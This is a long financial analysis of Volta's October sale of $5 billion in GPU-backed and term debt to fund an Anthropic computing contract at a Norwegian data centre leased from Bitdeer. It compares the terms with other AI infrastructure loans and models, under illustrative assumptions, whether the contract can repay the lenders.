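JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sold Volta's debt on Thursday 15 October, the day after investors' deadline to commit. They found buyers for the full $5 billion, but had to cut the price to 95 cents on the dollar and give lenders better protection. CoreWeave's bonds were falling sharply that week, and other AI debt had been weak for at least a month.

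### The market before the sale

In September traders quoted loans for Oracle-linked data centres at about 90 cents on the dollar. By the four-year approximation, that discount adds 2.5 percentage points to a loan's yield, compared with 0.5 to 0.75 points at the 97 to 98 cents that Volta's banks first suggested. Investors could buy existing data-centre loans at a large discount, so new borrowers had to compete with those prices.

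Some data centre debt was already in trouble. *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*, published by The Information, describes bond investors getting tougher on lower-rated companies. In September, for example, CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions to raise money. This was a bad sign for Volta, whose customer had much weaker credit than Meta. The same month, Campbell, in *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours*, reported trouble with data centre debt linked to Jane Street, a trading firm that spends heavily on AI computing.

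CoreWeave's junk bonds then fell far enough for traders to call them distressed. The Business Times reports that their yields passed 15% in the week of the Volta sale, during a wider sell-off in technology companies. CoreWeave had originally borrowed through unsecured notes at an effective rate of 9% to 10%, including borrowing costs beyond interest, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

CoreWeave's bondholders are in a weaker position than Volta's lenders. They have no claim on particular chips, and the lenders to CoreWeave's subsidiaries get paid from the customer contracts first. So 15% was not the market rate for a loan like Volta's. But a fund manager offered 11.5% by a company with no history could get several points more from an established neocloud by accepting lower priority for repayment.

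### Why investors objected

CLO managers disliked Volta's loan from the start, partly because it had no credit rating and their funds' rules depend on ratings. These rules typically require a minimum average rating and limit loans rated Caa or CCC, near the bottom of the junk range, to about 7.5% of the fund.

A fund manager who wants to buy an unrated loan can ask a rating agency for a private estimate of its credit quality, but this takes time and requires information from the borrower. Without an estimate, the fund usually has to treat the loan as if it had a very low rating.

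A $500 million CLO with a 7.5% limit can hold $37.5 million of these loans. If it already holds $30 million, buying $10 million of Volta's debt puts it $2.5 million over the limit. The fund must then usually count the excess at market price, instead of full value, when it tests whether its loans cover its own debts. If it fails that test, cash meant for shareholders goes to repaying the fund's lenders. A manager has little reason to risk this for one loan, even at a yield of 11% or 12%.

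The deal's size was another problem. CLOs usually put no more than about 2% of their money into one borrower, which is $10 million for a $500 million fund. To place even half of Volta's debt with CLOs of that size, the banks would have needed about 250 of them to buy the maximum.

Volta had also never borrowed in this market, so investors had to analyse the company from scratch in little more than a week. Falling prices gave them a reason to wait, since a fund that agreed to pay 97 cents might find a few days later that it could have paid less.

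The missing rating made the loan hard to sell mainly because of CLO rules, so it is weak evidence about whether Volta can repay. Private credit funds and hedge funds usually aren't bound by those rules and could have bought the loan at the first price if they thought it was a bargain. Too few did, which suggests that investors also had doubts about the price.

### The final terms

The banks settled on the higher of the two spreads they had first suggested and cut the price by 2 to 3 cents. The table compares the first offer with the terms The Business Times reported after the sale. The dollar amounts and the final yield are estimates.

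| Term | First offer, early October | Sale, 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Amount owed | $5.012 billion | About $5.012 billion |
| Spread over SOFR | 6.25 to 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Price per dollar of debt | 97 to 98 cents | 95 cents |
| Cash raised, before fees | $4.86 billion to $4.91 billion | $4.76 billion |
| Yield | 11.21% to 11.75% | About 12.2% |
| Early repayment | No penalty reported | Penalty, size not public |
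| Investor protections | Not public | Stronger, details not public |
| Credit rating | None | None, but certain ratings would change the interest rate |

The first offer's yields imply a benchmark rate of about 4.46%. With that rate, the approximation gives:

yield ≈ 4.46 + 6.5 + (100 − 95) ÷ 4 ≈ 12.2%

A full calculation also gives about 12.2% if Volta keeps the whole loan for six years and SOFR doesn't change. The lenders would earn about 12.6% if Volta repaid everything after four years, and about 12.8% if it made equal yearly payments over six. These figures leave out the early-repayment penalty.

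Volta owes about $251 million more than investors paid for the debt, a gap equal to more than four-fifths of the $300 million it had raised in venture funding. The chip loan raises about $3.53 billion in cash, or $98,000 per GPU, although Volta owes $103,000 per GPU. The term loan raises about $1.235 billion, $65 million less than the letters of credit that Bitdeer expects.

Volta may have received slightly more than this. The banks had underwritten the term loan, and if they had promised Volta a price above 95 cents, they had to cover the difference.

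The banks cut the price instead of raising the spread, so Volta received less cash at the start but its yearly interest did not rise. Selling at 95 instead of 97 cost Volta about $100 million. Raising the yield by the same half a point through interest would have cost it another $25 million a year. The price cut therefore saves Volta money only if it keeps the loan for more than four years.

The early-repayment penalty makes early refinancing less attractive to Volta. If the halls open on time and Anthropic pays its bills, other lenders may offer Volta a much lower rate in a year or two. If Volta accepted, the investors who took the early risk would lose a loan paying 11% interest just as it became safer. Refinancing the whole debt at 8% would save Volta about $150 million a year, and a 2% penalty would equal about eight months of those savings.

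The Business Times doesn't say whether a rating would raise or lower the interest rate. A good rating would presumably lower it, since Volta would otherwise have little reason to ask for one. Each quarter-point reduction would save Volta about $12.5 million a year. DiMauro and Hoffman had reported a credit-rating provision two days before the sale, so the banks did not add it at the last minute. A rating could also help existing lenders, because CLOs could more easily buy a rated loan from them.

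Two days before the sale, 李 proposed treating a higher spread or a smaller loan as a sign that investors had little appetite for this kind of risk, and a smooth sale as a sign that money was still available, perhaps at a higher cost. The result was somewhere in between. Volta apparently got the full amount, including the $3.7 billion that the banks had not promised, but paid one of the highest rates yet for AI infrastructure.

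The banks raised Volta's yield by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point during the sale, less than the increase of as much as 1.75 points that JPMorgan and MUFG made on CoreWeave's debt in August. But Volta's yield started much higher, and its banks also added the penalty and the stronger protections.

### Did the loan close?

By 5 December neither Volta nor the banks appear to have announced that the loan had closed or that Volta had drawn any of it. Banks fix a loan's terms and each investor's share when they sell it. The loan closes later, when the borrower and lenders sign the final documents and meet any remaining conditions. The borrower may not draw all the money at once.

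The financing has probably closed. Bitdeer can terminate the lease if Volta is late in providing financial support, and Bitdeer still listed the $4.7 billion lease among its highlights on 10 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026). Ten days later, several hundred people were fitting out the site for a start at New Year. If the financing had collapsed, Bitdeer would have had to tell its shareholders that it had lost such a large tenant.

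This evidence is stronger for the term loan than for the chip loan. The lease depends on the letters of credit, which the term loan supports, and the banks had promised to provide that money anyway. Volta doesn't need to pay for all its chips until they arrive. If it can draw the chip loan in stages, as CoreWeave usually does with its loans, much of the $3.7 billion may still have been undrawn in early December.

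No public announcement confirms that the banks issued the letters of credit. Bitdeer may have given Volta more time to arrange them, because it had good reasons to keep its tenant. Bitdeer's gross margin fell to 3.4% in the third quarter, from 23.4% a year earlier, and its net loss grew to $125.5 million, according to Jones. The Tydal lease should be far more profitable than Bitdeer's overall business was that quarter.

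The buyers' names are not public either. CLOs probably bought less of this loan than they would of a normal leveraged loan, and private credit funds, hedge funds and other investors with looser rules probably bought more. The lower price would have attracted funds that specialise in risky debt. A few large investors may also have taken most of the loan in return for the stronger protections, since big buyers have more power to negotiate.

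There appears to be no published price for Volta's loan since the sale. Leveraged loans don't trade on an exchange, and dealers mostly give their quotes to clients and paying subscribers. Other AI investments did badly in the following weeks. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of mostly technology shares, fell 5.5% on 5 November. By the end of the month, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 had traded below 75 cents on the dollar. Volta's loan may well have fallen below 95 cents on the dollar, but its security and floating rate should have limited its losses.

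Volta doesn't appear to have obtained a rating. CoreWeave's August loan, which also relies partly on Anthropic, gives some idea of the rating Volta could expect. That loan was rated Ba2 and BB+, with a guarantee from an established company. Volta's debt has no such guarantee, and Volta hasn't yet run a large site, so a lower rating seems likely. Volta may get a better rating if it waits until Anthropic has started paying.

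### Debt sold since October

Lenders have continued to finance AI chips and have charged some borrowers far less than Volta. On 30 November, banks were selling a $4.3 billion CoreWeave loan secured on chips that serve Meta, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The loan was offered at a spread of 3.25 points and a price of 98.5 to 99 cents on the dollar, which gives a yield of about 8%, some 4 points below Volta's. CoreWeave expected the loan to be rated investment grade, although the company itself is rated junk.

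SpaceX borrowed at a similar rate without a customer contract behind the debt. On 4 December it filed the terms of a lease for up to $51.3 billion of GPUs, which Cape Fear Advisors describes in detail. A company managed by the investment firm Apollo buys the chips and rents them to SpaceX. SpaceX pays 15% of the cost of each batch up front, or about $7.7 billion if it takes all the chips. It pays off the other 85% in 19 equal quarterly instalments, plus a financing charge that averages about 8.28% a year.

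The lease works much like a loan in which SpaceX provides 15% of the money itself. All three agencies rate SpaceX investment grade, and it can pay the rent with revenue from its rockets and its Starlink satellite internet service if its AI business earns less than expected. If Volta could borrow for its chips at 8.28%, it would save about $100 million in interest in the first year.

In the same week, Core Scientific, a data centre landlord, raised money through a 364-day bridge loan, which is meant to last until the borrower finds longer-term funding. The short term left the lenders with little long-term risk. Core Scientific had drawn $925 million. The spread starts at 3.5 percentage points and rises in three steps to 4.75, and the company must use any new debt or equity it raises to repay this loan first.

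| Debt | Status in early December | What lenders mainly rely on | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta, $5.0bn | Sold in October | Anthropic's contract (reported), chips and cash | About 12.2% (estimated yield) |
| CoreWeave, $4.3bn | On sale since November | Meta's contract and chips | About 8% (estimated yield) |
| SpaceX, up to $51.3bn | Final terms filed | SpaceX's own credit and chips | 8.28%, fixed |
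| Core Scientific, $925m drawn | In use | Parent guarantee and quick repayment | About 8% at first, rising to about 9.2% |

These rates are only roughly comparable. SpaceX's is fixed, while the others move with SOFR, and Core Scientific's excludes any discount or fees. But these differences are too small to explain why Volta paid about 4 percentage points more than CoreWeave or SpaceX.

### Is the market closing?

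Cape Fear Advisors argues that lenders still had plenty of money but had become choosier about who would repay them, contrary to the view that debt markets were closing to AI companies. It says the price of this equipment debt depends on which company backs it. Its best evidence is CoreWeave's loans. CoreWeave pays an effective 7% on its March 2026 loan, which relies on Meta, and 9% and 11% on its May and August loans, which it guarantees itself.

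Fermi, a company developing a campus for data centres, is at the expensive end, paying effective rates of 12.3% to 16.9%. Its lenders have security over turbines and other power equipment, but its only tenant so far has signed a non-binding letter of intent. Volta has a customer under contract but still pays almost as much as Fermi does on its cheapest loan.

Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, proposes a stricter test. He argues that lenders now want a source of repayment that doesn't depend on the price of computing, because chips lose value faster than borrowers pay off their loans. He cites an index showing that rental prices for Nvidia's H100, an older chip, fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. Meta can pay from advertising and SpaceX from Starlink, but Anthropic's income comes from AI, so by this test Volta should have had great difficulty borrowing.

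Feeley quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as saying on 25 October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres. But Volta, one such company, had borrowed $5 billion ten days earlier. Musk also has an interest in the claim, because SpaceX sells computing to AI companies and would gain if investors gave up on smaller rivals. He was still right that lenders strongly preferred companies with other income.

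Even the strongest borrowers had to pay more, so choosier lenders can't explain everything that happened. CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan in March had a spread of 2.25 points, and the similar one in November started at 3.25. The spread on loans CoreWeave guarantees itself also rose by a point, from 4.5 in May to 5.5 in August. The Meta-backed loan was 2.25 points cheaper than the CoreWeave-guaranteed one in the spring, and the gap between the August and November loans was the same. Most of the increase therefore seems to have applied to all borrowers, although the second comparison is imperfect because a CoreWeave-guaranteed loan would probably have cost more in November than in August.

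SpaceX's terms tightened as well. Its financiers' commitment letter in October mentioned only quarterly rent, but the final lease added the 15% upfront payment. SpaceX may have offered that payment to get a lower rate, but either way it gave the financiers more protection.

CleanSpark had to make big concessions even though it was building for Meta, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that the customer's name decides the price. A likely reason is that investors in a new building must first trust a lower-rated company to finish it, whereas CoreWeave's lenders have a claim on chips that earn money soon after they arrive. A strong customer therefore helps most when little could delay or prevent the customer's payments from reaching the lender. Volta has a weaker customer than CleanSpark and also needs someone else to finish its building.

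Some companies seemed unable to raise longer-term debt for a while. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reported in late October that the neocloud Nebius had taken a 364-day bridge loan from Citi while participants in the junk-bond market waited for the US midterm elections. Bigger companies could still raise money, and Oracle sold $20 billion of shares and bonds on election day. Two days later, the Dutch bank ING was reportedly auctioning about $500 million of data centre loans. Ehsan points out that a bank may do this to reduce its exposure to one industry, so the auction isn't evidence that the loans were bad.

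The evidence suggests that borrowing became more expensive for everyone and lenders became very selective about newer companies, but the market did not close completely. Volta could still borrow because it was willing to pay 12.2%. ZanKore, which is raising $3.1 billion for GPUs in Indonesia, tried to pay much less. Voltgrid News reported a spread of 3.3 percentage points, about half of Volta's. The terms of Nvidia's promised support were also still unfinished. ZanKore's banks underwrote the loan in September and missed their October target for selling it. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs avoided that position with Volta's chip loan.

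## Whether the contract can repay the debt, 2027 to 2036

If Anthropic pays the full reported price and the chips work, each year Volta should have about $1.26 for every dollar it owes lenders that year. A price cut of about 15% would use up that margin. These figures come from an illustrative model, because Volta has not published its costs, its repayment schedule or the terms of Anthropic's contract.

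### A normal year

The model covers one full year with all four halls running. It assumes that the whole $10 billion is for Tydal and arrives evenly over six years.

| Item | Per year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from Anthropic | $1,667 million | $10 billion over six years |
| Rent | $294 million | Average for the 16-year lease |
| Electricity | $58 million | Full load at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour |
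| Other running costs | $100 million | A guess, about $2,800 per GPU |
| **Cash available for lenders** | **$1,215 million** | |
| Chip loan payment | $877 million | Equal yearly payments over six years |
| Term loan interest, less income on its cash | $85 million | Pays 11%, earns 4.5% |
| **Debt service** | **$962 million** | |
| Left over | $253 million | Before tax, fees and head office costs |

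The chip loan payment comes from the standard formula for clearing a debt in equal instalments:

A = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) = $3.712 billion × 0.11 ÷ (1 − 1.11⁻⁶) ≈ $877 million

P is the sum borrowed, n is the number of years and r is the interest rate, here a SOFR of 4.5% plus the spread of 6.5 percentage points. In the model, the cash in the account repays the term loan's principal in 2032, an assumption based on PitchBook's description.

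The coverage ratio is 1.26 ($1,215 million divided by $962 million). CoreWeave's lenders required 1.15 when Meta was the customer and 1.35 when the customers were below investment grade, so Volta's margin looks thin for an untested company with no guarantor. The actual margin may be a little better because rent starts low, averaging about $250 million a year over the first six years, which gives a ratio of 1.31.

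Higher interest rates would add fairly little to the cost of this floating-rate debt, given its size. If SOFR rose by one percentage point, the chip loan would cost about $26 million more a year. The term loan would have no extra net cost, because its cash would also earn more interest.

An advance payment from Anthropic could make the debt harder to repay. If Anthropic paid 15% in advance and Volta credited it against the last bills, as CoreWeave generally does, Volta would receive only about $170 million in the sixth year and fall about $1.25 billion short. To cover that gap, it would have to save nearly all of its surpluses from the first five years, which would total about $1.26 billion.

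The result also depends on the loan's six-year term. CoreWeave repays the principal on its guaranteed loans from May and August over about four and a half years, according to Cape Fear Advisors. On that schedule Volta's coverage ratio would be only about 1.03, which may be why its lenders accepted a longer loan.

### Delays, higher costs and a weaker contract

Volta probably can't make a full loan payment in 2027 even if Bitdeer delivers on time. If Volta needs three months to install the equipment in each half of the site, it would earn about $1.04 billion that year. After rent and running costs, it would be about $260 million short of the principal and interest due in the model. It could comfortably pay the interest alone, so the lenders have probably agreed to wait for the principal. The two CoreWeave loans each allow about six months before repayments begin.

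The table shows what would happen in a year when full payments were due. Debt service is $962 million in every row.

| Case | Cash available | Coverage ratio | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | $1,215 million | 1.26 | $253 million surplus |
| Bitdeer delivers six months late | $557 million | 0.58 | $405 million shortfall |
| Volta installs the chips six months late | $410 million | 0.43 | $552 million shortfall |
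| Electricity costs 10 cents and other running costs double | $1,056 million | 1.10 | $94 million surplus |
| Anthropic negotiates a 20% price cut | $881 million | 0.92 | $81 million shortfall |
| Anthropic leaves and a new customer pays half as much | $381 million | 0.40 | $581 million shortfall |

Higher running costs are the easiest problem for Volta to withstand. It could still pay its lenders if electricity and other running costs both doubled, though it would have little left for anything else.

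A long delay is much worse, since it would cost Volta more than the $300 million it raised from venture investors, whether Bitdeer or Volta caused it. Volta presumably owes no rent on halls that Bitdeer delivers late, but it owes the rent if it is late itself. Drawing the loan in stages would help, because Volta wouldn't pay 11% interest on money for chips it had nowhere to install. Lenders have agreed to release money for another Anthropic project in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

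A delay also pushes income past the end of the loan, which falls due in October 2032. If Anthropic's six-year contract starts six months late, the last $830 million or so of its payments moves from 2032 into 2033.

Volta has little power to refuse if Anthropic, its only announced customer, asks for a lower price. A lender facing an $81 million shortfall might rather accept smaller payments than seize 36,000 GPUs. If market prices fell, Anthropic could use that leverage to ask for a discount, even if it could easily pay the original price.

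The contract may also be easier to leave than its six-year term implies. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing about a computing deal under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end that deal with 90 days' notice. If Volta's contract had the same clause, its lenders could count on only about $410 million of the $10 billion at any time. They are unlikely to have lent $3.7 billion for chips on those terms, but the SpaceX deal shows that the headline value of a computing contract can be much more than the customer must pay.

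### What the chips would have to earn

Lenders can still get their money back after Anthropic leaves if the chips are worth enough. The table compares the debt, assuming equal yearly payments, with the equipment's value if it fell evenly over six years or over three. Both values start from an equipment cost of $147,000 per GPU, which assumes that the loan covers 70% of the cost, as CoreWeave's August loan does.

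| End of year | Debt per GPU | Value with a six-year life | Value with a three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90,000 | $123,000 | $98,000 |
| 2 | $76,000 | $98,000 | $49,000 |
| 3 | $60,000 | $74,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | $42,000 | $49,000 | Nothing |
| 5 | $22,000 | $25,000 | Nothing |

If the chips last six years, they are always worth slightly more than the debt, but if they last three, they are worth less than the debt by the end of the second year. Even with a six-year life, they would be worth slightly less than the debt from the third year onwards if the loan had covered 90% of the cost.

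CoreWeave's accounts use the six-year figure. The company raised its estimate from five years in 2023, citing better hardware, software and data centre design, as Cape Fear Advisors notes. A longer estimate also makes a company's profits look better by spreading the cost of the chips over more years. But CoreWeave found new customers for its older A100 chips, which is better evidence of a long useful life than an accounting estimate.

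Lenders seem less confident. CoreWeave repays its guaranteed loans about a year and a half before the equipment's accounting life ends, and SpaceX will pay off each batch of its leased GPUs in 4.75 years. That gives those lenders some protection if the chips age faster than expected. Volta's lenders have less protection because their loan lasts six years.

The best argument for a shorter life is that old chips can keep working but earn very little. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100 fell by about 57% in roughly two years, according to the index Feeley cites. The same fall would cut the model's implied price for Anthropic from $5.29 per GPU-hour to $2.27. Rent, electricity and running costs at Tydal come to about $1.43 per GPU-hour whatever the customer pays, so income after those costs would fall by 78%, from $3.86 to 84 cents.

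If Anthropic left after three years and the lenders took over the chips and the lease, the lenders would need about $4.22 per GPU-hour to collect the rest of the loan on schedule, or about $3.62 if they allowed an extra year. Below those prices, they would lose some of the principal and interest due to them. Below $1.43, they would do better to switch the machines off and sell them.

If they sold the chips immediately, they would need $60,000 for each GPU and its share of the other equipment, after selling costs. Investors who bought the loan at 95 cents on the dollar would break even at about $25,000 per GPU.

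The lenders could lose most of their money if Anthropic left earlier and rents fell. If it left after two years and they rented out the chips at $2.27 for another four, they would recover about 30 cents on the dollar. That assumes they found a customer at once and rents stopped falling. Goldman's strategists expected lenders to recover an average of 56 cents on leveraged loans in general.

H100 rents may overstate the decline, because the index began during the severe shortage of 2023. More recently, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that computing bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter. In that market, Volta could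 probably have replaced a lost customer at a good price, but its lenders need the market to stay strong for several years.

It is also hard to tell whether $3.7 billion is a reasonable amount to lend against this equipment. The chip loan comes to about $31 million per megawatt of IT capacity. Cleary Gottlieb puts the cost of a whole AI data centre at $21 million to $31 million per megawatt, including $8 million to $14 million for the building. That leaves roughly $13 million to $17 million for GPUs and servers, about half of what Volta is borrowing per megawatt. The law firm's range probably reflects older and cheaper equipment. Tully (2026) says in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that GPUs and other gear make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, which fits Volta's loan much better.

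### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic had much more money by the end of November 2026 than when Volta announced its contract. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). By 31 October its run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Volta's contract, at $1.67 billion a year, is about 2% of that.

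Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its November IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares, so Anthropic itself received about $79.4 billion before fees, based on the share numbers and $83 price that Anthropic (2026) published.

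Anthropic's profitability is harder to judge. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and pay in shares, it made a profit in both quarters, although its margin fell from 19% to 15%. Most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

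The main reason for doubt is how much Anthropic has promised to spend. EconoTimes reports $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, about 30% more than its run-rate revenue in October. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

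Anthropic could probably still pay its computing bills through 2030 if its revenue stopped growing. At $81 billion a year, it would take in about $344 billion by then. Its September funds and the share sale would bring the total to about $570 billion. After the stated commitments, roughly $28 billion a year would remain for staff and everything else. The extra computing payments would use up much of that if they fell due in the same period.

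Falling revenue would be much more dangerous, and Anthropic's customers can leave more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or quit with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue for that quarter. Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70%, by value, of seven computing deals worth $630 billion.

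Those binding deals could help or hurt Volta. If Volta's contract is equally binding, Anthropic would save money by first dropping short-term capacity, which costs more anyway, or giving SpaceX notice. If Anthropic can leave Volta cheaply, Volta would be an obvious place to cut.

Most of the risk comes late in the contract, so lenders' exposure depends heavily on Volta's repayment schedule. With equal payments, only about $1.5 billion of the chip loan would be outstanding after four years. If all the principal falls due in 2032, the full $3.7 billion would still be outstanding at the end of 2030. Anthropic faces another $449 billion of commitments after that date.

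### What lenders charge for Anthropic's promise

Lenders have already priced Anthropic's credit in a larger deal. Epoch AI describes $34.5 billion of debt that finances TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom supports $30 billion of it. The largest part, $24 billion, pays 5.75%. The other $4.5 billion lacks Broadcom's support and pays 8.5%, but its investors are also repaid last.

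Volta's lenders earn about 12.2%, nearly 4 points more than the investors who are repaid last in the TPU deal. Some of the gap may come from the weaker market in October, but both groups rely on Anthropic's payments and on chips that lose value. The difference suggests that lenders were at least as worried about Volta as about Anthropic. In the TPU deal, Anthropic leases the equipment directly from a company set up to own it. At Tydal, the lenders could go unpaid if Volta fails to deliver a working service, even if Anthropic has plenty of money.

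### Does strong demand protect the lenders?

The optimistic case is that Volta sells something scarce. Broadcom's Hock Tan says demand for computing exceeds supply, and Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for short-term capacity supports that view. Anthropic also has good reason to keep paying for chips, because it earns more from its computing than it used to. According to Tully, it took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, compared with less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025.

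There were signs that this could change. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Anthropic is also developing its own dedicated infrastructure, so it should depend less on companies like Volta by the time their contract ends.

If Volta loses Anthropic for a reason specific to the two companies, such as a dispute or a missed deadline, high demand protects lenders well because another AI company could take the chips. The protection is much weaker if Anthropic stops paying because demand for AI has fallen. Volta accounts for only about 1% of Anthropic's commitments, so if Anthropic were in that much trouble, it would probably give up capacity elsewhere too. Volta would then be competing with much larger suppliers for a new customer.

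The lenders earn more for taking this risk, with Volta's debt yielding about 4 percentage points more than the Meta-backed CoreWeave loan offered in November. If lenders lost 70 cents on the dollar in a default, as in the case above where Anthropic leaves after two years, the extra yield would compensate them for a default risk of about 6% a year, or roughly 30% over six years. Anthropic seems less likely than that to stop paying, at least before 2030. But Volta could also default because of its own mistakes or Bitdeer's delays, so the yield looks fair but not especially generous.

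### The four years after Anthropic

Anthropic's contract should end around the start of 2033, but Volta can't leave the lease until the end of 2036. Volta would owe about $1.2 billion in rent during those four years. That is close to the $1.3 billion of letters of credit, but neither Volta nor Bitdeer has said they chose that figure to cover the gap.

If Volta has paid off the chip loan by then, the old chips would have to earn only about $1.42 per GPU-hour, or 27% of Anthropic's price, to cover rent, electricity and running costs. That may be possible if computing is still scarce. But if GPU rental prices keep falling as fast as the H100's did, each six-year-old chip would earn about 42 cents an hour.

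In that case Volta would have to install new chips, and would probably need to find another large customer and borrow billions again. Already having the halls and a grid connection could make this easier, since power for data centres in Norway may be harder to get by then. Volta might also be able to pass the halls to another company, if the lease allows it.

Once Volta had used the cash in the account to repay the term loan, it would also need new backing for the letters of credit. Six years of surpluses in the model total about $1.5 billion, enough to secure the remaining rent. But Volta would have to leave that money untouched while trying to build several gigawatts of new sites, and covering its 2027 shortfall would already have used some of it.

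### Who loses first if payments stop

Shareholders would lose money first, starting with any investors with equity in the Norwegian project. Volta's shareholders, including Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, could lose more than their interest in Tydal, because lenders may also have a claim on the rest of the business. The Business Times names the borrower as Volta Infrastructure Holdings, which appears to be the parent company.

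The chip lenders would probably come next. They could take over the GPUs, but the chips are useful at Tydal only while somebody pays Bitdeer. As long as the chips earned more than about $1.43 an hour, the lenders would have a reason to keep paying the rent and take what was left. They would be repaid slowly and might lose much of what they lent.

This would also protect the term lenders, because Bitdeer could not draw on the letters of credit while it was receiving its rent. The lenders might miss out on interest payments but keep most of their principal.

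If the chips didn't earn enough to cover the rent, the chip lenders would do better to remove and sell them. Bitdeer would then claim on the letters of credit, and the banks would take the term lenders' cash to cover the claims. If that happened after three years, about $1.95 billion of rent would remain before Volta's exit date, more than enough to use up the term lenders' whole cash account over time. The term lenders could therefore take losses later than the chip lenders but lose a larger share of their money. Investors who bought both loans would want to avoid this, and might accept very little income from the chips for a while to keep the rent paid.

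The banks that issued the letters should lose little or nothing. The discount left the cash backing the letters about $65 million short, which is the banks' main risk unless Volta has made up the difference.

Bitdeer is the best protected, because it has both the building and the banks' promises. In the same example, the letters wouldn't cover about $650 million of rent, but Bitdeer would lose that money only if Volta couldn't pay and Bitdeer couldn't find another tenant. It could claim the rest sooner if the lease lets it demand future rent at once, rather than only as each payment falls due.
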